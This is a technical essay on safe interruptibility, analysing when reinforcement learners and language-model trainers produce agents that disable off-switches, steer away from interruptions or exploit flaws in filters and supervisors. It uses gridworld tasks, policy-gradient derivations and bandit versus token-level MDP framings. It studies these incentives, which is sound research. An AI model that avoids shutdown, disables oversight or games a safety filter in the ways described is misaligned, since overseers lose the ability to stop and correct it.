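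### The off switch and the whisky

The other two tasks come from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In the off-switch task, an agent walks through a warehouse to a goal worth 50 and loses 1 per step. One cell on the direct route stops the agent with probability 0.5 and holds it there until the episode ends. Episodes last at most 100 steps. A button off the direct route disables the interruption, and the agent is meant to leave it alone.

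In the whisky-and-gold task, reaching the gold is again worth 50, and the agent can drink a flask of whisky on the way for an extra 5. Drinking it sets the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its moves are random and it takes much longer to reach the gold. Here the designers wanted the agent to avoid having its actions changed.

In the original experiments, A2C, a policy-gradient method with a critic, learned to press the button, although this changed its return by only about 4. Rainbow, which ignored the interruptions, drank the whisky. It avoided the whisky when it used Sarsa's update instead of Q-learning's. The researchers had also turned off a standard Rainbow feature that adds up the rewards from several actual steps before using an estimated value. With this feature on and set to three steps, Rainbow also quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the random moves then affected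 its estimates directly.

Langlois and Everitt repeated both tasks with their four learners. They used a smaller grid for the whisky task and added one cell to the warehouse so that interruptions depended only on the current state. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not press the button and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy pressed the button and avoided the whisky.

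The paper's main text gives 15 runs per learner and 100 million steps, but its appendix on the experimental setup gives 10 runs and 10 million steps. Langlois's code for the paper, *MAMDP Experiments*, also uses 10 runs. The result for Virtual Sarsa in the off-switch task is the least reliable. Learning was very slow there with decaying learning rates, so Langlois and Everitt used a fixed rate of 0.1, which their convergence theorem does not cover. Individual runs switched back and forth between strategies. Toward the end, Virtual Sarsa became more likely to press the button, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to the fixed rate.

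No learner did what the designers wanted in both tasks, because each either accounts for changes to its actions or ignores them. An engineer can get around this by recording the executed action after an interruption but the proposed action after the whisky. Q-learning will then ignore the interruptions and learn that whisky makes the gold harder to reach. But the engineer has to know in advance which changes the agent should ignore, and recording the proposed action works only if the change depends on nothing but the state and what the policy does in that state.

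### Policy gradient when the trainer masks forced actions

The experiment with REINFORCE used a single choice among three arms, which paid 1, 0 and −1. The override favored arms that the policy was unlikely to choose. The evolution strategy learned to choose the worst arm with probability 0.65 and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always picked the best arm and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two better arms and earned the least, −0.54.

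REINFORCE does not always maximize the reward it receives under overrides, because its formula includes the gradient of log π but not how a change in π would change the override. Interruptions in the 2016 sense are simpler because whether they occur depends on the history, not the policy. The standard argument behind REINFORCE gives a clear answer for these interruptions. The derivation below is not in Langlois and Everitt's paper.

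Take an episode of finite length with γ = 1. At each step, before the model acts, the system decides with probability θ I(sₜ) to interrupt. It records mₜ = 1 if the model chose the action and mₜ = 0 if the interruption policy did. The probability of the whole episode is then a product, to which each step contributes the environment's probability of the next state and one of these factors:

(1 − θ I(sₜ)) π(aₜ | sₜ)  if mₜ = 1

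θ I(sₜ) πᴵᴺᵀ(aₜ | sₜ)  if mₜ = 0

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only π depends on the model's parameters, φ, so every other term disappears from the gradient:

∇ log P(episode) = Σₜ mₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Multiplying by the return and averaging over episodes gives the gradient of Jᴵᴺᵀ(φ), the expected return with interruptions included:

∇Jᴵᴺᵀ(φ) = E[ Σₜ mₜ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

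Rewards from before step t drop out because the action at step t cannot affect them. The baseline b(sₜ) still adds no bias. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that using a group's average reward as the baseline also adds no bias in the limit of a very large group.

A trainer who masks the forced actions (gives them zero weight) therefore gets an unbiased gradient of the return with interruptions included. The mask removes the forced action from the update but leaves its consequences in the return of every earlier step.

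Suppose a robot chooses between a corridor and a detour. The corridor leads to a reward of 1, but half the time an interruption stops the robot there and it gets 0. The detour passes a button that disables the interruptions, and it gives a reward of only 0.8 because it is longer. The robot currently picks each route with probability 0.5. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of taking the corridor, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 times the corridor's value minus the detour's. Without interruptions, this is 0.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.05, so the corridor becomes more likely. With interruptions, it is 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.075, so the robot learns to take the detour and press the button. Masking the forced stop doesn't change this gradient, because the robot itself chose the route.

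*Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization* (Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano, 2024) proves a closely related formula for networks that route data packets. A neural network controls the traffic while the queues are short, and an older policy, known to be stable, takes over when they grow too long. Steps under the older policy have zero weight in the gradient, but the value of each action the neural network takes includes the effect of later takeovers. The theorem concerns long-run average cost and takeovers that always happen in a fixed set of states, whereas the formula above allows random interruptions in finite episodes. Wigmore and colleagues expect the neural network to learn to keep the queues short enough to avoid takeovers, which is desirable in their application because long queues mean long delays.

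To make policy gradient ignore interruptions, a trainer would have to change the return as well as mask the forced actions. The trainer could, for example, replace Gₜ with the estimate of a critic trained as in Safe Sarsa, with next actions drawn from π. If the robot's own policy is always to walk on to the end, this critic would value the corridor at 1, and the gradient would again be 0.05. The estimates of a critic trained to predict observed returns would still include the effects of interruptions. GRPO has no critic, so the trainer would have to add one.

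Masking also has a drawback. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026), which uses a language model to guide simulated robots, points out that the policy learns nothing from the steps on which something else is in control. The policy can therefore remain unreliable in the states where interventions are most common. A common remedy, which the paper describes, is to add a loss term that trains the policy to copy the intervening actions on those steps.

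### When forced actions count as the model's own

A trainer who keeps no record of interruptions, or does not use it, will produce some of this copying by accident. The update then treats forced actions as if the model had chosen them, which adds another term to the masked gradient:

E[ Σₜ (1 − mₜ) (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here aₜ comes from πᴵᴺᵀ. Training a model to imitate demonstrations uses the same expression with a weight of 1 in place of Gₜ − b(sₜ). If the return after a forced action is above the baseline, the model becomes more likely to take that action itself, so it imitates the interruption policy, and if the return is below the baseline, it becomes less likely to. When rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no baseline, the weight is never negative, so the extra term can only produce imitation.

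For example, suppose the baseline in the corridor is 0.5. If an operator forces the robot to stop and it earns nothing, the weight is −0.5 and the robot becomes less likely to stop. If the forced stop prevents a collision and the robot later earns 1, the weight is +0.5 and the robot becomes more likely to stop. The baseline now also affects the average update. It didn't before because ∇ log π averages to zero over actions drawn from π, but generally not over actions drawn from πᴵᴺᵀ. The same choice between masking and crediting arises for a language model when other software inserts tokens into its response.

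*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an upper limit on such errors for training systems in which one program generates the responses and another, with slightly different probabilities, computes the gradient. The error is at most twice the product of three quantities: the largest advantage (the return less the baseline), the largest gradient of the log probability, and the average total variation distance between the two distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). In a task with one decision, overriding 5% of decisions makes the distance at most 0.05, so the error is at most a tenth of the product of the other two quantities. Rare overrides therefore cause little imitation in a single update, though the effect can build up over many updates.

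A trainer may know how often interruptions occur without knowing which actions they produced. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic* derives a gradient for this case, which weights each action by the probability that the model chose it:

(1 − θ I) π(a | s) / [θ I πᴵᴺᵀ(a | s) + (1 − θ I) π(a | s)]

Suppose θ I is 0.5, the robot's own policy stops with probability 0.1, and the interruption policy always stops. A stop then gets a weight of 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. Walking on gets a weight of 1, since only the robot's own policy could have chosen it.

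The trainer can also credit the action the model proposed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) analyzes this design, which treats a safeguard as part of the environment. The critic then has to learn the safeguard's effects from data alone. When interruptions do not depend on the proposal, crediting the proposal gives the same average update as masking. A proposal that never took effect doesn't affect the return, so its term averages to zero and only adds noise.

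When a filter blocks particular proposals, the two methods give different updates. Masking the blocked steps biases the update because it ignores that the model's own proposal led to the block. Crediting the proposal gives the correct gradient, and the model learns to propose actions that the filter allows. This leads to fewer dangerous proposals if the filter is reliable, but the model can also learn to exploit any flaw in the filter.

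In the Simulation-Oversight task, neither method gives the full gradient. The supervisor's decision to abort depends on what the policy does in simulation, but neither update credits actions in simulation for avoiding an abort in reality. A policy-gradient learner should therefore learn to choose the simulation and exploit the flaw there, as Empirical Sarsa did.

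## When the two descriptions give the same training update

The probability of a response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens before yₜ. Suppose the response is "17 × 24 = 408", where "408" has a probability of 0.4 and each of the other five tokens has a probability of 0.95. The log-probabilities sum to 5 × (−0.051) − 0.916 = −1.17, which is the logarithm of 0.31, the probability of the whole response.

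In the contextual bandit, REINFORCE moves the model's parameters by

(R − b(x)) ∇ log π(y | x)

where R is the reward and b(x) is a baseline that depends only on the prompt. In the token-level MDP, it moves them by

Σₜ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, the return Gₜ equals R at every token. With the same baseline b(x), the factor R − b(x) comes out of the sum, leaving the gradient of log π(y | x). The two updates are therefore identical for every response, not just on average. A discount factor below 1 breaks this equality. With γ at 0.99, a token 100 steps before the end gets only 37% of the reward.

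*REBEL* (2024), which presents a training algorithm for language models, explains why the bandit description is possible. Each token is added to the text, so the sequence of actions determines the state, and the whole sequence can serve as one arm of a bandit. The number of arms grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10³⁰ different six-token responses. According to *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025), machine translation researchers used this description before large language models existed, with a full translated sentence as the action.

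### If each token had its own reward

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that giving every token the same reward does not bias the update, even though some tokens surely contribute more than others. The proof assumes that every token has a true reward that nobody can measure and that the score of the response is the sum of these rewards. REINFORCE with only the total score then has the same average gradient as REINFORCE with the true token rewards.

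For example, suppose a correct setup is worth 0.3 and a correct final calculation 0.7. The return for the final token is 0.7, but the trainer uses the total, 1.0. The extra 0.3 was fixed before the model chose that token, so it acts as a baseline and its contribution to the update averages to zero.

This is the strongest argument for training on whole responses, because it holds even if the task has intermediate rewards. But it is about the average over many responses, and a trainer with a limited number of responses also has to consider noise.

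### The argument that the token-level MDP is a bandit

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, go further and call the token-level MDP degenerate. They note that the usual setup treats the state as only the actions so far and spreads the credit for the final answer evenly over all tokens. Under these assumptions, they argue, GRPO amounts to a form of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. Here the model writes the examples itself, and a checker sorts them into correct and wrong.

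To test this, they trained models with a simpler method that raises the probability of correct responses and lowers that of wrong ones, weighting both equally. GRPO's weights depend on how often the model succeeds. At a success rate of 25%, they are the +1.7 and −0.6 of the earlier example, and at 75% they are +0.6 and −1.7. The two datasets were GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and Countdown, where the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The scores are percentages of test problems solved.

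| Model and test | GRPO | PPO | Correct and wrong responses, equal weights | Correct responses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | – | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | – | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | – | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | – | 65.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 84.6 | – | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 56.0 | – | 54.9 | 56.9 |
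| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 82.4 | 81.9 | 83.7 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.1 | 91.8 | 91.5 | – |

GRPO and the equal-weight method score within two points of each other on GSM8K, but they differ more elsewhere. GRPO leads by 5.5 points on Countdown with the 1.5B model, which is more than chance would usually produce on 1,000 test problems. Samineni and colleagues also tested the Llama-3.2-3B models trained on GSM8K on a harder set, MATH-500, where GRPO scored 34.0 and the equal-weight method 49.4. The untrained model scored 40.8, so GRPO made the model worse at these problems and the equal-weight method made it better, though Samineni and colleagues describe the difference between the two methods as slight.

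The similarity on GSM8K is not surprising, because REINFORCE without a baseline would also use weights of +1 and −1 if correct answers received a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1. Apart from prompt filtering and any scaling by length, the equal-weight method is therefore a policy gradient whose average is twice the gradient of the success rate. It has the same objective as REINFORCE even if it is called supervised learning.

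One of the two assumptions, that the state consists of past actions, is a fact about text generation. It makes the bandit description possible, but partial responses still differ in value. The other, that credit is spread evenly, is a design choice in GRPO. PPO uses a critic to assign credit differently in the same MDP. Most of the experiments compare methods that all spread credit evenly, so they cannot show whether finer credit would help. Only the two PPO results are relevant to that question, and in them the critic brought no improvement on short math problems.

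### Averaging over length

GRPO in its original form also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Neither description includes this division, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, not their average. With a baseline of 0.25, each token in a wrong response would have a weight of −0.25 without the division. With it, the weight per token is −0.0025 in a wrong response of 100 tokens and −0.00025 in one of 1,000 tokens.

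If the baseline b is held fixed, the averaged update is the gradient of the expected value of (R − b)/L, where L is the response length. This quantity rises when correct responses get shorter or wrong responses get longer, so training encourages both.

Samineni and colleagues argue that this explains much of the growth in response length during training, which DeepSeek's researchers had attributed to better reasoning. They tracked response length as the 1.5B model trained on Countdown. Under GRPO and the equal-weight method, wrong responses first became shorter and then much longer, while correct ones grew only slightly. When the model trained on correct responses alone, both lengths stayed roughly constant.

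These results link the growth to training on wrong responses. They are weaker evidence for the paper's claim that even credit causes it. Without the division by length, even credit gives the ordinary REINFORCE update, which rewards length only if length helps the model succeed, so the division is the more likely cause. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division.

### Probability ratios and clipping

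The REINFORCE identity assumes that the current model wrote the responses. After one update step, the rest of the batch comes from an older version of the model, and trainers correct for this with the ratio of the text's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. In the bandit description, the whole response has a single ratio, which is the product of the token ratios. PPO and GRPO instead use a separate ratio for each token.

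All these ratios equal 1 at the first step, so the updates agree there, but they diverge later. If a response has two tokens with ratios of 1.2 and 1.1, the exact correction multiplies both tokens' contributions by 1.32. The per-token method multiplies the first by 1.2 and the second by 1.1. This makes the per-token gradient biased, as *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) notes of PPO.

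Trainers accept this bias because the exact ratio is unstable. If an update makes each of 1,000 tokens just 1% more probable, every token ratio is 1.01, but their product is about 21,000. A few responses can then dominate the update. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) gives this variance as the reason the per-token approximation became standard.

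The best argument for whole-response ratios applies when all tokens share one score, as in GRPO. Two responses might share the beginning "17 × 24 =" and then continue with "408" and "398". *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) points out that per-token ratios treat the shared tokens the same in both responses, even if the new model has become much more likely to write one ending than the other. A per-token ratio makes more sense when each token also has its own estimate of credit. Without such estimates, according to *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025), the ratio mainly gives some tokens more weight than others.

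*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes a compromise called GSPO, which still uses one ratio for the whole response but computes it as the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. In the example, this gives 1.01 instead of 21,000. The geometric mean is no longer the exact correction, but it is stable because its logarithm lies between −c and c whenever every token's log-ratio does, however long the response is. The logarithm of the full product can be as large as c times the number of tokens, as *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) shows.

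The choice of ratio also determines what clipping removes. Suppose 999 tokens in a correct response have a ratio of 1 and one token has a ratio of 3. PPO's clipping removes only that token's contribution. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the ratios, which is only 1.001, but its permitted range is far narrower than PPO's. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* sets the upper limit at 1.0004, so the entire response would drop out of the update. A third method, used as a baseline in *Regularized Score Centering* (2026), multiplies the ratios together, which gives 3, and drops the whole response if that product is outside the permitted range. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) argues for blocks of several tokens, a unit between the single token and the whole response, because single-token ratios miss dependencies that span several steps.

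### Critics and per-token penalties

A critic can estimate the value of a partial response, which the bandit description has no way to represent. Suppose the critic correctly values the text at 0.4 both before and after the model writes the "=" sign. With a baseline of 0.4 for the whole response, the "=" sign gets +0.6 in the 40% of cases where the answer is correct and −0.4 in the other 60%. This averages to zero, but each individual response still makes the sign more or less likely, even though writing it didn't change the expected reward. If the trainer instead uses the change in the critic's prediction, the sign gets a credit of 0 every time.

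PPO implementations usually use a parameter λ to mix these two kinds of credit. At λ = 1, the credit for a token is R − V(sₜ), the final reward minus the critic's prediction. The critic's prediction is then only a baseline, so even a bad critic leaves the average update unchanged. At λ = 0, the credit is V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) for every token before the last. This credit is much less noisy, but errors in the critic bias the update. According to He and colleagues, λ is typically between 0.9 and 0.95.

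Despite the title of their paper, He and colleagues expect a well-trained critic to give PPO an advantage over GRPO, especially in reasoning tasks where some partial responses are far more promising than others. They also propose a critic-free method that samples several continuations from points within a response and compares their average scores. This avoids the critic's errors but requires generating many more responses.

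Penalizing each token often gives the same training update as penalizing the whole response once. To keep a model close to a reference model, π_ref, trainers commonly subtract β log(π/π_ref) from the reward at each token, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) writes out this reward, with the score for the response added at the last token. The token penalties sum to β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), which is the penalty on the whole response in the bandit description. When γ is 1, REINFORCE has the same average update in both cases, by the argument He and colleagues use for token rewards.

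GRPO instead puts a separate penalty for each token into the loss and differentiates it while holding the sampled text fixed. The update therefore leaves out how an early token affects the penalties on later ones, so the equivalence no longer holds.

### Whether token-level values contain useful information

Rafailov and colleagues argue that a language model already contains token-level values, even after training that treats responses as single actions. They study Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Its inventors derived it for a bandit. Rafailov and colleagues derive it again for the token-level MDP and find that, for the best policy under a penalty of strength β,

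β log [π(yₜ | sₜ)/π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)] = r(sₜ, yₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The values here account for the penalty. When a token has no reward of its own, the left side equals the change in value that the token causes. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the probability of "408" from 0.4 to 0.8 while lowering that of "398" from 0.3 to 0.1. The formula gives "408" a credit of +0.07 and "398" a credit of −0.11, although training used only comparisons of complete responses.

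Rafailov and colleagues also report that beam search, which develops several promising partial responses at once, improved the output of a model trained this way. This is some evidence that the token-level values are useful. The mathematics alone doesn't show that they are, because it also implies that any language model, however poor, has the best values for some reward function. Whether that function resembles what people want depends on the training.

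Zhong and colleagues make the strongest theoretical claim for the token-level view. In their setting, a learner searches for the best response of H tokens from a vocabulary of size A. If it sees only a score for each complete response, it may have to try all Aᴴ of them. If it sees a reward for every token, Aᵏ⁺¹ tries can be enough, where an expert model gives the best response a probability of at least A⁻ᵏ. With ten possible tokens, six positions and k = 1, token-level rewards reduce the number of tries from a million to 100.

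The saving comes from the extra rewards, though, not from calling each token an action. In the proof, the token rewards are log-probabilities under the expert model, so the learner gets detailed feedback on every attempt. A token-level MDP with a single reward at the end has the same million possibilities as the bandit.

Zhong and colleagues' practical method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), obtains token rewards from a DPO model and then trains with PPO. A model trained from Llama-3-8B with RTO had a length-corrected score of 27.0 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.5 for standard PPO. The style-corrected scores on Arena-Hard were 20.3 for RTO and 16.2 for PPO. RTO also reached PPO's level with an eighth of the data.

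He and colleagues ask whether the gain from such methods comes from finer credit assignment or from added information. The comparison with PPO doesn't settle this, because RTO also changes the total reward, giving higher totals to responses that the DPO model favors. In principle, a trainer could add up RTO's token rewards and give the sum at the end of the response. Plain REINFORCE would then have the same average update as it does with token-by-token rewards, and any remaining advantage of rewarding each token would come from lower noise or a better critic.

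### Credit over longer runs

Noise matters more as episodes get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment published up to July 2026. Zhang finds that giving every token the same credit works reasonably well for a single response, even one of several thousand tokens, because only a few of its choices are critical. It works poorly for agents that take 10 to 100 or more turns with tools, because one wrong call early on lowers the credit of dozens of good actions after it. He roughly estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times lower over 100 turns than for a single response.

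Several methods Zhang covers try to measure credit within a response directly. VinePPO samples new continuations from partial responses and uses their average reward in place of a critic. In published tests, it outperformed PPO on GSM8K and the harder MATH problems, which suggests that accurate token-level values can help even with a single final reward. InT, a 2026 method, has the model propose changes to individual reasoning steps and checks whether they alter the outcome. Zhang cautions against ranking such methods by their published scores because the papers use different models, data and computing budgets.

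Samineni and colleagues based their argument on the state being just a record of what the model chose. Tool use also removes this feature, because a web page or a program's output is not one of the model's actions. REINFORCE still works, because the environment's probabilities do not depend on φ and drop out of the gradient. But one can no longer describe the whole run as a single action that the model selected.

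### What depends on the choice

The model, the text it writes and the REINFORCE update are the same whether the problem is described as a bandit or as a token-level MDP. The model therefore also learns the same thing from an event halfway through a response. Suppose the model can open with a careful method that succeeds 90% of the time or a quick one that succeeds 60% of the time, and it chooses each equally often. A fault then ruins half of the careful responses at random, so they succeed only 45% of the time. Under either description, REINFORCE makes the quick method more likely, because the reward for the whole response already reflects the fault's effect.

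A critic can reverse this. Suppose it was trained only on responses the fault did not affect (removing truncated responses from a critic's training data could have a similar effect). It assigns 0.9 to the careful opening, 0.6 to the quick one and 0.75 to the prompt. At λ = 0, the first token of the careful method gets +0.15 and that of the quick method gets −0.15, so the model shifts toward the careful method. At λ = 1, the average credit is 0.45 − 0.75 = −0.30 for the careful method and 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15 for the quick one, so the model again shifts toward the quick method.

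The token-level description makes the λ = 0 update possible, since that update requires values for partial responses, but a trainer can adopt the description without using such an update. By contrast, the conditions of the interruption theorems refer to states, actions and later steps, so one has to choose a description before checking them.

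## Which description the interruption theorems need

An interruption in the 2016 sense needs a history, a decision about whether to take over, and an action to replace. In language-model training, that action can be the whole response in the bandit, a single token in the token-level MDP, or a whole message or tool call in the turn-level MDP, where the tool's reply becomes part of the next state. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes language agents at the turn level, with a reward only at the end of the episode and γ typically set to 1. The choice of description determines how much an interruption replaces and whether the model has anything left to do afterward.

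### One action and no later state

In the bandit, an interruption can only replace the whole response. For example, a system might answer some prompts with a fixed refusal, whatever the model would have written. The initiation function can depend on the prompt, because the prompt comes before the action, but not on the response.

The episode then ends, so there is no next state to value. Q-learning's update for prompt x, response y and reward R becomes

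Q(x, y) ← (1 − α) Q(x, y) + α R

Sarsa's update is the same as Q-learning's here, because the two rules differ only in how they value the next state. Neither update contains θ. Sarsa does not meet the definition in Orseau and Armstrong's two-state example, but here it learns the same values as Q-learning, as long as the trainer records the response the system actually issued.

Policy gradient is also harmless in this case. If the trainer masks the replaced responses, the average update for a prompt is

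(1 − θ I(x)) E[(R − b) ∇ log π(y | x)]

An interruption that replaces 80% of the responses to a prompt cuts the update for that prompt to a fifth without changing its direction. This is still true with a group-average baseline, because the other responses stay independent of the one being judged even if the system replaced some of them. The interrupted prompt has less influence on training, however, which can matter when many prompts compete for the same parameters.

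The model also can't steer toward a safer state, because its response to one prompt doesn't affect which prompt comes next. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, there is no adversarial state incentive.

The adversarial policy incentive can remain if the override depends on what the model writes. Suppose a response containing computer code earns a reward of 1, but a filter replaces 80% of such responses with a refusal worth 0. A response in plain words earns 0.6 and always passes. A learner that assigns the reward to the proposed response estimates an average of 0.2 for code and 0.6 for plain words, so it learns to avoid code. Q-learning that assigns the reward to the issued response still values code at 1 and keeps proposing it. This filter isn't an interruption in the 2016 sense, because whether it replaces a response depends on the proposed action, but it fits the modified-action MDP.

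A stop halfway through a response doesn't fit the bandit description, because the resulting text depends on what the model had already written, but an interruption policy must pick its response from the prompt alone. Anyone who uses the bandit description must therefore treat such a stop as part of how the environment scores the response.

### Early tokens and later overrides

The token-level MDP can represent the stop, and with it the problem that the theorems address. Take the model that can open with a careful method, which succeeds 90% of the time, or a quick one, which succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose that a monitoring program, at a fixed point in every careful response, tries to force the end marker with probability 0.5. It never does so in quick responses. The careful opening is then worth

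0.9 × (1 − 0.5θ)

which falls below 0.6 once θ exceeds ⅔. A learner that maximizes the reward it collects will switch to the quick method, although the careful one would be better without interruptions. Q-learning would still value the careful opening at 0.9. This repeats the structure of the two-state example, with the decisive choice some tokens before the forced one.

A model that always chooses the quick method fails even the weak version of the definition, which averages the shortfall over all steps. The shortfall is 0.3 at the start of each response. It can be zero later in a quick response, since the better method is no longer available. But if responses have at most H tokens, the average shortfall is always at least 0.3/H, so it cannot approach zero.

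Treating each token as a step makes longer replacements difficult. Orseau and Armstrong require a fresh random draw at every step, so an interruption that inserts a 50-token message needs 50 successful draws. At θ = 0.9, the message arrives intact about 0.5% of the time. For it to arrive intact 99% of the time, θ must be about 0.9998. In the turn-level MDP, the same message takes one draw. A forced end marker avoids this problem because it is a single token.

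The turn-level MDP can represent steering too, because a model's early tool calls can affect whether an operator replaces a later one. It can represent a change to a few tokens inside a message only as a replacement of the whole message.

The result of a tool call can also depend on facts that are missing from the transcript. Suppose a server is down 20% of the time, and the operator can see when it is down but the transcript doesn't show it. If the operator replaces every call that is about to fail, the remaining calls always succeed, and even Q-learning will estimate values as if the server were always up. This happens because the transcript is not a full Markov state and the interruptions depend on the missing part. An operator who stops work for an unrelated reason, such as the end of a shift, doesn't cause this error. Plain text generation doesn't have this problem, because the text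 so far is the full state.

### Prefixes form a tree

The convergence theorems assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which a language model can't do within one response. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the states as a tree in which each text has exactly one parent and different tokens lead to separate branches. It contrasts this with computer games, where an agent can often return to an earlier position. After writing "17 × 24 = 398", a model can add a correction, but it can't return to the state that ends in "=". *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same property by dividing the states into separate layers, one for each step.

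Whether the condition holds therefore depends on what follows the end marker. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) make the end marker lead to an absorbing state, where nothing more happens, so the states do not communicate. If the end marker instead leads to a new prompt, and every prompt keeps coming back, the model can finish its current response and later write any other text, so the states communicate through the resets.

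This second reading is consistent with the 2016 paper. Orseau and Armstrong list episodic tasks, alongside communicating MDPs, among the settings where an agent can explore everything infinitely often. Their proof for Q-learning requires nothing else from the condition. In a tree, one can check layer by layer that this exploration happens. If a prompt recurs forever and the model tries every first token infinitely often, it reaches every one-token text infinitely often. The same reasoning applies to the second token and all later ones.

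Resets are less reliable in the turn-level MDP. If an agent deletes a database, it stays deleted in the next episode unless the trainer restores it along with the prompt.

### Without discounting, the length limit has to do the work

The 2016 and 2021 papers both assume that γ is below 1. Language-model trainers usually set it to 1, and *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the undiscounted, finite-horizon setting as standard for sequence generation. This matters because the proofs use γ to shrink errors. An error of 0.1 in the value of the next state becomes an error of 0.09 in the current entry if γ is 0.9, but it stays at 0.1 if γ is 1.

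A finite horizon can replace discounting. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025), for instance, permits γ = 1 in its definition of an MDP only when the number of steps is finite. The values can then be determined from the last step backward. The value of the end marker after "17 × 24 = 408" is the reward, 1, because there is no later state to estimate. Once that entry is right, the entry for "408" has a correct target, and then so does the entry for "=".

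This argument fits into Orseau and Armstrong's proof, although they do not work it out. Their convergence lemma allows a weighted measure of error. One such measure divides the error in each entry by the number of tokens that could still be written, including the current one. An entry with k tokens left depends only on entries with k − 1 left, so the weighted error of its target is at most (k − 1)/k times the largest weighted error in the table. With a limit of H tokens, this factor is at most 1 − 1/H, which is below 1, as the lemma requires. The bound is 0.83 for six tokens and 0.9999 for 10,000.

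The process must be certain to end. Han and Hu assume this for every policy they consider and note that trainers enforce it with a maximum response length. *Stochastic Shortest Path Games and Q-Learning* (2014) relies on a similar condition for undiscounted two-player games. If one player's policy guarantees that the game ends, the other player's problem has the shrinking property that discounting would provide.

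### Exploration is out of reach

The two conditions above can be repaired on paper, but the requirement to try every action in every state infinitely often can't be met in practice. Samineni and colleagues write the state space as all token sequences up to a maximum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 10,000, there are about

100,000^10,000 = 10^50,000

such sequences. A training run that wrote 100 million responses of full length would visit at most 10^12 of them, and most only once. Calling the problem a bandit doesn't help, since it turns the same sequences into 10^50,000 arms. Even for six-token answers, a system that wrote a billion responses per second would need about 30 trillion years to write each one once.

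Trainers also don't usually explore in the way the theorems require. The model samples from its own current probabilities, and Xie and colleagues prove that this can fail even with two possible actions. Their result concerns preference-based training with a penalty of strength β for departing from the starting model. If the starting model gives the better action too little probability, the learner may remain well short of the best policy for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. The proof does not cover training on verifiable rewards, but the same problem arises there because a learner can't reinforce an action that it never samples.

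Interruptions make rare actions rarer. If the model would write a certain continuation once in a million attempts and θ I is 0.9 at that point, the continuation appears once in ten million. Langlois and Everitt warn that occasional random actions do not guarantee exploration, because overrides may replace them too.

Language-model training works despite the size of the tree because a neural network can do well on texts it has never seen by applying what it learned from similar ones. The convergence theorems do not cover this case, because they apply to tables in which each entry is updated only from its own visits.

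### The conditions side by side

| Condition | Contextual bandit | Token-level MDP | Turn-level MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an interruption replaces | The whole response | One token | One message or tool call |
| Earlier actions can affect later interruptions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Finitely many states and actions | Yes, with a length limit | Yes, with a length limit | Yes, with limits on length and turns |
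| States communicate | Only through new prompts | Only through new prompts | Only if resets also restore the tools and files |
| Interruptions depend only on the state | Yes, if the prompt alone determines their probability | Yes, if the prompt and the text so far determine it | Not if the operator uses relevant facts missing from the transcript |
| Bounded rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discount below 1 | Irrelevant, with no later step | Usually not, but a length limit can replace it | Usually not, but a limit on turns can replace it |
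| A value table with decaying learning rates | No, a network | No, a network | No, a network |
| Greedy policy in the limit | Not guaranteed, because the model keeps sampling | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Unlimited exploration | Impossible in practice | Impossible in practice | Impossible in practice |
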